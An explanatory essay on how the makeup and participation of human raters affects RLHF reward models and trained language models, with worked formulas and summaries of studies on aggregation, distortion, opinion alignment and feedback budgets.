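Suppose a developer recruits 100 raters who match the population and has them judge many comparisons like this one. If everyone judges the same number, 40% of the labels favor A. But if the 40 people who prefer A each judge three times as many as the others, they produce 120 labels for every 60 that favor B. A then gets two thirds of the labels, although the raters are the same 100 people.

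The reward model cannot correct for this because its training formula contains only the scores of the two answers. If a share p of the labels favors A, the average training penalty is

−p · ln(q) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability of a choice of A under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty is smallest when q equals p, which happens when

score of A − score of B = ln( p / (1 − p) )

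*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes this as a classical result. B leads by 0.41 points when participation is equal, but A leads by 0.69 points when it is unequal.

Real reward models do depend on the mix of labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) trained three of them on data Anthropic collected in 2022, in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. Given pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, the model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The two sets of labels also covered different conversations, so the difference in labeling standards does not explain the whole gap.

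### From a score to behavior

At this stage the scores still reflect the disagreement. A lead of 0.69 for A means a third of the labels went the other way. Most of that information disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to earn high scores.

The penalty for leaving the starting model limits how far this goes. It lowers the reward for an answer that has become more likely than it was at the start, and raises the reward for one that has become less likely. The amount subtracted from the reward is β, the penalty strength in the earlier formula, times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its starting probability.

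When b is 0.1, a model that starts out giving A half the time incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln(2), or about 0.07 points per answer, if it moves to always giving A. That move would raise its average score under the skewed labels by about 0.35 points. The score minus the penalty is therefore highest when the model gives A almost every time.

The exact balance between score and penalty is

odds of A after training = odds of A before × exp(gap / b)

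where the gap is A's score minus B's. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this known solution to show how training can exaggerate preferences. Substituting the fitted gap gives

odds of A after training = odds of A before × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/b)

With b at 0.1, training raises the odds of A to B among the labels to the tenth power. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With equal participation, the trained model's odds are (40/60)^10, or about 0.017, so A appears about 1.7% of the time. With unequal participation, the odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, so A appears about 99.9% of the time.

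Even with equal participation, the model almost never gives the answer that 40% of people prefer. Unequal participation changes which group loses out. A larger b softens both effects:

| Strength of the penalty (b) | A's share, equal participation | A's share, unequal participation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 58.6% |

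At b = 1, the model reproduces the shares in the labels. At larger values, it stays closer to the even split it started with, but this also holds back the improvements the developer wants. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on a family of generative models, also covers this formula and describes the trade-off: a small b reduces variety and makes training less stable, while a large b limits how much the reward can rise.

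Some developers leave the penalty out. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, they often did so for reasoning models, whose rewards came from automatic checks. Raters' preferences don't affect such rewards. But if a developer dropped the penalty while training on human preferences, nothing in the formula would reduce the skew.

### How much skew does it take?

The people who prefer A supply half the labels if they label 1.5 times as often as the others. Near that ratio, small changes in their labeling rate have a large effect on how often the model produces A. With b at 0.1, the model produces A about 10% of the time if they label 1.2 times as often as the others, and 86% of the time if they label 1.8 times as often.

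Xiao and colleagues point out that a model trained only to maximize the score, with no penalty, would always give the answer with 51% of the labels and never the one with 49%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny shift in these shares can then completely reverse the model's behavior.

A small pool can also produce the wrong majority by chance. Suppose 40% of a population prefer A, and a developer recruits 31 people from it at random who all contribute equally. Thirty-one is the effective number calculated earlier for a pool in which 20 of 100 people do 80% of the work. There is about a 13% chance that most of the 31 will prefer A. With a thousand people, the chance is practically zero. A concentrated pool can therefore produce the wrong majority even if how much people work is unrelated to what they prefer.

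Both groups propose ways to keep the model giving the minority's answer some of the time. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that makes the model match the reward model's preferences. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues estimate from the comparisons how many people favor each answer, and aim to have the model give each answer at a rate that reflects its support. These methods address the exaggeration but not the unequal participation. In the example, a model that exactly matched the skewed labels would give A two thirds of the time, though only 40% of people prefer it.

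### How realistic is the example?

The calculation assumes one question, two answers, a reward model that fits the labels exactly, and training that continues until no further gain is possible. It also assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer and that the starting model is equally likely to give either one.

Unequal participation still skews the model when raters are careless or uncertain. If everyone picks their preferred answer only 80% of the time, A appears about 8% of the time with equal participation and 98% with unequal participation.

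The **starting model** can matter much more. If it gives A only once in a thousand times, the skewed labels raise A's share to about 51%, instead of the 99.9% reached from an even start. Such imbalances are common between specific texts. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small models, the starting model usually made one answer far more probable than the other, perhaps because long texts are less probable than short ones. An even start is more plausible if A and B stand for broad types of answer instead of exact wordings.

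Xiao and colleagues note that a reward model's scores may be on the wrong scale, in which case dividing them by b could correct the scale instead of exaggerating the preference. Developers can also stop training before the model reaches the extreme result, although training still moves it in that direction.

The 99.9% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real model, but the direction of the effect carries over. With two possible answers, extra labels for A raise A's score, and training on that score makes A more common.

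### Pooled comparisons as a vote

When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the reward model may rank one first even though most people prefer another answer to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their position on each voter's ranking. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none.

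A third answer to the question about the brother shows the difference. Answer C makes the same recommendation as A, but in one blunt line with no reasons. Everyone participates equally. The 60% who dislike being told what to do rank the answers B, A, C, while the 40% who want a recommendation rank them A, C, B.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
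| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

B beats each of the other answers head to head, and 60% of people rank it first, but A has the highest average and gets the highest score. Fitting the three scores exactly puts A about 0.31 ahead of B. With b at 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, A appears about 95% of the time. Without C, A would appear 1.7% of the time, even though people's preferences were the same.

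With three answers, the Borda count overrides a majority's preference between two of them when the less popular one does enough better against the third. For example, if B leads A by 20 percentage points head to head but A does 40 points better than B against C, A gets the higher score. An and colleagues list among the standard method's known weaknesses that it doesn't guarantee a win for the majority's favorite. If everyone prefers one answer to another, though, the method does give the preferred answer the higher score.

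A is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% rank B last. C's influence is harder to defend, because nobody ranks C first. Whoever decides which answers to compare can change the winner even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

Raters could also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to A, A's average would fall to 40% and B would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) considers it less pressing than in an election, because a model has many possible answers and the aim is to score them all, not to choose one winner. Most paid raters probably have little reason to misreport.

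A more common problem is that a label does not record how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Suppose 80% of customers lose one point of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grants would add an average of 1.2 points per customer, but customers would prefer the answer without them in 80% of comparisons. This would happen even if all customers gave equal amounts of feedback, and low-income students who are not customers would give none.

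Instead of pooling everyone's labels, developers can estimate a reward model for each person and then combine the models, as *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes. If the developer gives everyone equal weight, someone who labels three times as often gets a more accurate model of their preferences but no extra influence. The developer must know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person for this to work.

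### Topics the raters never saw

Voters choose among the candidates on a ballot, but a reward model must also score answers that no rater has judged, to questions that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig describe this as a major difference between RLHF and voting. They represent it by treating each text as a list of features and each person's preferences as weights on those features.

Suppose one feature is whether an answer makes a firm recommendation, and all of the labels come from questions about family finances. With the skewed labels, a firm recommendation is worth 0.69 points. If the reward model applies that weight everywhere, a user who asks whether to stop taking a medicine will also get a firm recommendation. People who like decisive advice about money may want more caution about medicine, but no rater could express that. Real reward models learn features that nobody has listed,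 and a feature's weight may vary by topic, so the developer cannot easily predict how far a preference will spread.

Some evidence suggests that removing a topic from the training data does not make a reward model neutral about it. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements, such as everyday and scientific facts, to false ones. They removed the explicitly political content they found in the data, but the models still usually gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. This does not show that raters' political views caused the lean. Reward models are usually built from pretrained language models, which may already have had one, and some subtle political content may have remained in the data.

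Raters' useful judgments may also fail to carry over beyond the data they came from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) distinguishes whether a reward model has learned the preferences in its own data from whether those preferences remain useful when the questions or the style of the answers change. Accuracy on new examples from the same source measures only the first. A developer with a narrow pool of raters could therefore see excellent test results and still know little about how the reward model scores answers on other subjects.

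### Does RLHF still serve the average user?

If one reward model has to stand for many people, it may describe nobody in particular. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person it describes a "mythical user" and measure how much real users lose. They define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the trained model achieves

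taking the worst case over all the preferences a population might have. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of the achievable benefit.

In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and a number k describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At k = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at that value of k, because choices do not fully reveal how strongly people feel. RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model has a distortion of at most about 6.4.

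Limiting how far training can move the model makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues found populations for which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with k. In their example, most people value the third of three answers highly and the first a little, while a tiny minority values only the second. Raters mostly compare the first two answers with the third, and the second beats the third slightly more often than the first does because of its few devoted supporters. The starting model almost never gives the third answer, so in practice the trained model can only give one of the first two. It gives the second, which is worthless to nearly everyone. In this analysis, direct preference optimization has the same weakness.

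*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and a fourth researcher, gives a more favorable result. It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model gives. The paper analyzes a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the reward scores can be. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. If they differ, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as k × B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. An answer 20 times as common in the comparisons as in the starting model's output corresponds to a B of about 3, and one 1,000 times as common corresponds to a B of about 7.

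Developers can come close to meeting this condition by having raters compare answers from the starting model. The paper's summary for general readers concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. That is a fair reply to the exponential result, but it concerns guarantees, and even the best guarantee allows users to lose more than half of the achievable benefit in the worst case at k = 5.

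The condition concerns which answers raters compare, not who the raters are, so it does not cover unequal participation. Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater is a new random draw from the population whose average utility they measure. If some people label more than others, the closest equivalent guarantee is for an imaginary population in which each person counts once for every label they supply.

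The question about the brother shows how much the two populations can differ. Suppose people get a utility of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. If A and B are the only answers available and b is 0.1, equal participation gives an average utility of about 0.60, almost the best possible. Unequal participation reduces it to 0.40, a loss of a third. But if each person were counted once for every label they gave, the average would be about 0.67, also almost the best possible, so a developer looking only at the labels would see nothing wrong.

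The loss can be much larger when a small group does most of the labeling. If 5% of people prefer A and label 25 times as often as everyone else, A appears about 94% of the time and the average utility is about 0.10, when 0.95 was achievable. Activity does differ on that scale on Community Notes, where the average rater in the most active 1% gave about 54 times as many ratings as the average rater in the bottom 90%.

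But if how active raters are is unrelated to what they prefer, and the effective number of raters is large, the favorable result should also hold approximately for the real population.

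## Do models take on the values of their raters?

If raters pass their values on to a model, its answers should come to resemble their views. That resemblance is weak evidence on its own, because a model also learns from its pretraining text, from example answers, and from judgments that follow a developer's instructions. A model might agree with young graduates because they rated it, or because they wrote much of the text on the internet. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the raters. Few such experiments exist, and most research compares finished models with groups of people.

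### Whose survey answers do models match?

The best-known comparison is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys into a test called OpinionQA. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it.

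Their measure accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always chooses the last scores 0. When answers are spread over several options, the distance is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one set of percentages into the other, which statisticians call the Wasserstein distance. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

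On most topics, the nine models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models tuned with human feedback tended to match the public less well than models with only pretraining, and they leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The scores for two OpenAI models show what this lean consisted of:

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (tuned with feedback) | Change |
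|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group less well, including liberals, but the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people. One reason for the general drop is that the model often put nearly all its probability on a single answer, such as an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden, while any real group is divided. Training can exaggerate a preference in this way even when the raters are perfectly representative.

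The two models also differed in ways other than human feedback, so the differences in the table may not all come from it. OpinionQA covers only American groups, whereas more than 80% of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey gave another nationality. Most of those raters had degrees, which could explain the lean toward educated people, but so could training on a lot of text by graduates. The models' leanings also varied by subject, and even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

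### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Reward models offer a closer test, because they learn directly from preference data. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 of the survey questions to seven open reward models. A reward model does not choose an answer, so Elle had it score each option and converted the scores into percentages:

share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

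The rest of the method was the same as for OpinionQA. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. But the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

That is nearly the opposite of the 2023 result. If reward models simply copied their raters, one would expect a different result, since the paid pools with published figures were mostly graduates.

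The measure may be partly responsible. If a reward model gives all four options similar scores, the formula produces about 25% for each. Such a model would score 1 with a group that is evenly divided among the options, but only 0.5 with a group that unanimously chooses the first, even though the model has no leaning. Groups whose members disagree more could therefore rank highly with many reward models. Elle did not compare the models' leanings with the opinions of the people who had trained them, so the study cannot show where those leanings came from. Most of the study's data also date from 2024.

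### Which annotators do models resemble?

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared models with individual people instead of group averages. They had four small models from the Llama and Qwen families judge how hateful, violent, offensive or unacceptable online messages were. For each message that a person had also judged, they calculated a non-conformity score, which measures how unusual the person's label was given the model's probabilities. They summarized each person by the three quartiles of these scores, and each model by a similar set of three numbers, calculated only from messages where the model's label matched nobody's.

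The researchers then found the quarter of annotators closest to each model and counted how many came from each of ten demographic groups. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter. When they built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the figure was about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and 21 to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. The second group was the largest, with 169 people.

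Lai and colleagues regard this pattern as robust because it hardly varied between models or datasets. But the same people did the annotating each time, so repeating the comparison does little to rule out chance. Among 169 men, the difference between 25% and 21.5% is about six people. If ten groups of 150 were drawn at random, the highest and lowest shares would typically differ by about 11 percentage points, more than the gap the researchers found.

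These annotators had not trained the models. Lai and colleagues suspect that pretraining text explains the mismatch, and conclude that adding more annotators from a group would not fix it. Their study can't establish that, because it didn't train a model on anyone's labels.

### Training on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to a direct test, in which only the raters differ. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers all responded to requests about gender. They came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see a wide range of problematic answers.

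Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Given the statistical method, these percentages are probably differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in the average rating.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each side of a comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

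Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for it than those trained on Black participants'. The paper describes these differences as three to five percentage points. Ratings changed only the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

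Conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but GPT-4o-mini gave the models trained on their ratings lower scores for it. One possible reason is that strict raters reward only answers that clearly show a quality, while generous raters also reward weaker ones. Another is that the groups value different kinds of emotional awareness and GPT-4o-mini recognizes some better than others. Because GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, a lower score does not mean that conservatives would have found the model trained on their ratings less emotionally aware.

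This is the best available evidence that changing the raters changes the model. But all seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, so their agreement shows that the result holds across models, not that it would hold for a new sample of people. Each participant saw only five of the 1,761 answers, so the groups also judged partly different material. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

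### Rating format and disagreement

The same experiment tested decisions that a developer makes after choosing the raters. For toxicity, several of these mattered more than whether the ratings came from women or men:

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two categories | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |
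| Every rating kept instead of only unanimous ones | −0.203 |
| Training on every rating instead of no training | −0.242 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but part of the advantage probably comes from having more data. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, so a rule that keeps only unanimous ratings leaves about 260. The two-category version also dropped every neutral rating.

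A fairer comparison is between averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote, since both give each answer one label. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by 0.158. If two people call an answer harmless and a third calls it very toxic, the vote discards the third opinion, while the average moves toward it. Counting dissenting ratings therefore seems to help even when the number of labels is about the same.

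The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained models for both qualities at once, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity about eight times as much as a reinforcement learning method did on the same amount of data.

The choice of raters mattered relatively more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's ratings raised the emotional awareness score by 0.083, and the gap between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.049, more than half as large. For toxicity, the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings was only about a seventh as large as the effect of training on everyone's ratings. The influence of a group of raters can therefore vary considerably between qualities, even within one experiment.

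### Did raters teach models to overuse certain words?

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Some commentators have blamed raters in Africa, where such words may be more common in formal English. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Juzek and Ward first had two versions of a small Llama model continue thousands of medical abstracts, one version from before post-training and one from after. The later version used some words far more often. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, with many of these words in one abstract and few in the other. They left out the most notorious words, which participants might have recognized.

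The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries where English is widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in these regions. They excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

A preference that small could still matter, because under the earlier formula, with b at 0.1, it would turn an even split into about 72%. But the preference may not exist. A simple test that treats every choice as independent finds a significant difference from 50%. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated choices by the same people and about the same abstracts, but the result they report for it tests whether the rate differs from 0%, not from 50%. The same figures imply a plausible range of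 about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%.

The results for "nuanced" also fit poorly with the theory. That word had the largest increase, but when it appeared in the wordier abstract, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

The experiment tests whether people from places where companies hire raters like these words. It does not test whether this preference changes a model, because the researchers did not train one on the choices. It also had no comparison group, so it does not show that people elsewhere would choose differently. Juzek and Ward themselves suggest that raters anywhere might skim an unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality.

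### Do groups of raters really disagree?

Replacing one group of raters with another can change a model only if the groups judge differently. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, the study of everyday dilemmas described earlier, is the main evidence that they often do not. Raters from England, the US and all other countries each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. On the other three traits, these nationality groups differed by at most four percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was six points. People under 35 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time.

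These differences are small, but people from outside England and the US supplied only about 7% of the ratings. The study therefore provides little evidence about countries such as the Philippines and Bangladesh, where many of OpenAI's early raters lived.

This finding does not necessarily contradict the experiment by Ali and colleagues. A rating on a five-point scale partly reflects how generous the rater is, while a choice between two actions doesn't. Two people might pick the same answer as the better of two even if one calls everything "somewhat toxic" and the other calls everything "not toxic". The two studies also used very different material, and people may agree more about how to treat a friend than about offensive remarks on gender.

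The same study compared the raters with 25 models. When raters were evenly split on a dilemma, a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. When at least 80% of raters agreed, some leading models still recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20% of cases. For example, 90% of raters thought a manager should hide their own fear of layoffs from a worried team, but Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, recommended admitting it. These raters had not trained the models. Still, since the recorded demographic groups made similar choices on average, a different mix of ages, genders or nationalities from this pool would probably not have removed such differences between raters and models.

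### Do people reward what they say they value?

Even when raters have distinctive values, their ratings may not express them clearly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this using PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. Participants first stated how important seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity, were to them. They then rated answers from up to four models to the same request on a 100-point scale. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

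Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the request, the model and other features of the text. The same relative increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points, and in refusal language with 2.14 fewer. The median answer was only 57 words long, so people may often have rated longer answers higher because they were more useful.

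People's stated values had little connection with the features they rewarded. The researchers chose a measurable stand-in for each quality, such as warnings for safety, or numbers and names for factual content. People who considered a quality more important gave almost no extra weight to its stand-in. But most of the stand-ins were poor measures. For instance, participants did not find answers with more warnings safer.

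When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who cared more about a quality gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Ratings therefore reflect people's values, but only weakly. Part of the problem is that the reward model never learns why a rater chose an answer. If someone who cares about accuracy chooses a longer answer because it looks better informed, the reward model may learn to favor length.

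Knowing raters' demographics and experience with AI did not help predict their choices. A model that did not account for differences between raters put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding this information lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the model learned patterns that did not hold for new people. Groups could still differ in ways that would take more data to detect.

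Individuals did differ, particularly in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. The average of a randomly recruited pool with an effective number of 31 raters would typically be off by about 0.03. A developer could therefore learn that people tend to prefer longer answers even from a pool as concentrated as Anthropic's in 2022. Such a pool would be less reliable for a preference that varies widely between people and is close to zero on average, because the error could give the pool's average the wrong sign.

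### Where else could a model's values come from?

A reward model's values depend partly on the language model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built from Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

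Among ten leading reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues also found this pattern in the original Llama and Gemma models before any post-training, which points to pretraining as its source. The difference persisted when they trained new reward models on the two families with the same data and settings, so raters can't explain the difference between those models.

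The two families still had a lot in common. Among the ten highest-scoring words for each, relationship words outnumbered achievement words, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama. One-word answers are also very unlike ordinary use, so it is unclear how much the families would differ in a full conversation.

A model's values may also come from the example answers it imitates before preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that this earlier stage generally established their values, and that preference training rarely changed them much afterward. The researchers also built an artificial preference dataset in which they controlled the values expressed, and found that different training methods produced different values from the same preferences.

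If this holds for commercial models, the people who write example answers may have more influence than those who compare answers. At OpenAI in 2022, the same group of contractors did both jobs. Developers can now have a model write the examples, and some of the influence then passes to whoever trained that model.

The influence of developers' instructions is harder to separate from that of raters. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters what to prioritize and favored candidates who agreed with the researchers. A model that agrees with such raters will probably agree with the researchers too, so comparing opinions can't show which group influenced the model. Ali and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving everyone the same definitions, and ratings still differed between groups of raters. To measure the effect of instructions, researchers would need to give similar raters different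 instructions and train a model on each set of judgments.

### How much comes from the raters?

The share of a model's outlook that comes from its raters probably can't be given as a single percentage, because the effect of their preferences depends on how likely the starting model was to give each answer. Preferences strong enough to make a fairly common answer dominant can still leave a very unlikely one rare. The Llama and Gemma results complicate this further, since the starting model can also influence the reward scores, especially on questions that no rater has judged.

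Raters probably have the most influence over qualities that they judge directly and often, such as length, format, tone and offensiveness. Ratings clearly favored longer answers, and Meta's experiment with users' heart reactions showed that training on them can change a chatbot's manner. In the one experiment that compared models trained on different demographic groups, the groups' ratings changed the rated quality by three to five percentage points. A change of that size matters in a product with a billion users, but it is far too small to explain a model's whole character.

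The evidence is much weaker for political and moral outlook. Models tuned with feedback in 2023 leaned toward the views of liberal graduates, but several things besides the raters could have caused this, and the later study of reward models found a different lean. Identical preference data also produced different values when the starting models differed. To change its model's politics, a developer would probably have to change the example answers or the starting model, not only the people who compare its answers.

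## What does a tight budget do to the values learned?

No published study appears to have varied the price or effort of feedback, trained models on that feedback, and then compared the models' values. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two teams the same questions but different budgets, let each team hire raters as it saw fit and train a model on their feedback, then ask both models the same moral and political questions.

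The studies closest to this question measure skill rather than values. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compared two kinds of training data, example answers and preference judgments. They simulated prices for an example answer ranging from one-fifth to ten times the price of a judgment, and tested how well the resulting models solved school mathematics problems and followed instructions. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) also varies these relative prices and reports task performance.

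Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 training items, models did best when all of them were example answers, and that the best share of preference judgments grew with the budget. A developer with very little money is therefore better off paying a few people to write answers than paying people to compare them. *Value Drifts*, described earlier, found that example answers largely establish a model's values, so a handful of writers may have the most influence over those values when budgets are smallest. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

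Without a direct test, the best evidence is about the ways a developer can save money. The developer can have only a few people judge each item, record only the winning answer, skip checks on whether raters hold the opinions they give, or replace raters with a model.

### Who judges which item?

On a tight budget, only a few people judge each item, so the developer has to choose who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that this choice alone can change what a model learns, even when every rater answers honestly and each rater's workload stays the same. The choice would not matter if everyone could judge every item.

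In one paper's example, two raters, Alice and Bob, each have time to judge one of two answers, one about health and one about politics. Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, both may pass. If they swap, both answers are more likely to be labeled unsafe. Counting how many items each rater judged would not reveal this difference.

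The researchers tested this on DICES, a dataset in which over a hundred people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. To simulate a tight budget, they used only a few of each person's recorded judgments. Software predicted how each person would judge each new item from their past judgments of similar items, then chose the panels likely to produce the most "unsafe" labels. Each person's workload and every panel's size and demographic mix stayed the same. The researchers trained a small language model on each panel's average judgment. They then compared how many new items it flagged as unsafe with the number flagged by models trained on panels picked without using past judgments.

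| Design | Raters | Training items | Items per rater | Change in share flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset | 144 | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, more items | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

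The first two rows come from the same raters and differ only in which conversations the researchers used for training and testing, so the 63-point shift is a poor guide to results elsewhere. In the second split, an initial pair of models with ordinary panels flagged nothing. Steering may have raised many scores there without pushing them over the threshold.

The last result also depends on which ordinary assignments are used for comparison. The steered model flagged 5.5 points fewer items than models trained on the first two the researchers tried, but 6.1 points more than models trained on six others. The models trained on those six also disagreed with one another, on an average of 13% of items in that design and 0.2% to 5.5% in the other three, although the raters, their opinions and their workloads were the same each time. With a small panel, a model's decisions can therefore change by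 chance, even if nobody tries to steer it.

Steering also worked in both directions in a second dataset, where 48 people rated how hazardous road videos looked. With panels of three, the software could raise a model's average score by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lower it by 3.5, a gap of 7.04 points. The researchers then used a public rule that ignored past judgments to fix half of the assignments, and let the software choose only the rest. The gap fell to 2.76 points with the same number of ratings. With a different image model, it fell from 9.00 to 3.47.

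Doubling each panel to six people, which would double the cost of the ratings, left a gap of about 6.3 points. On this dataset, a rule that needed no extra ratings limited steering far better than doubling the feedback did.

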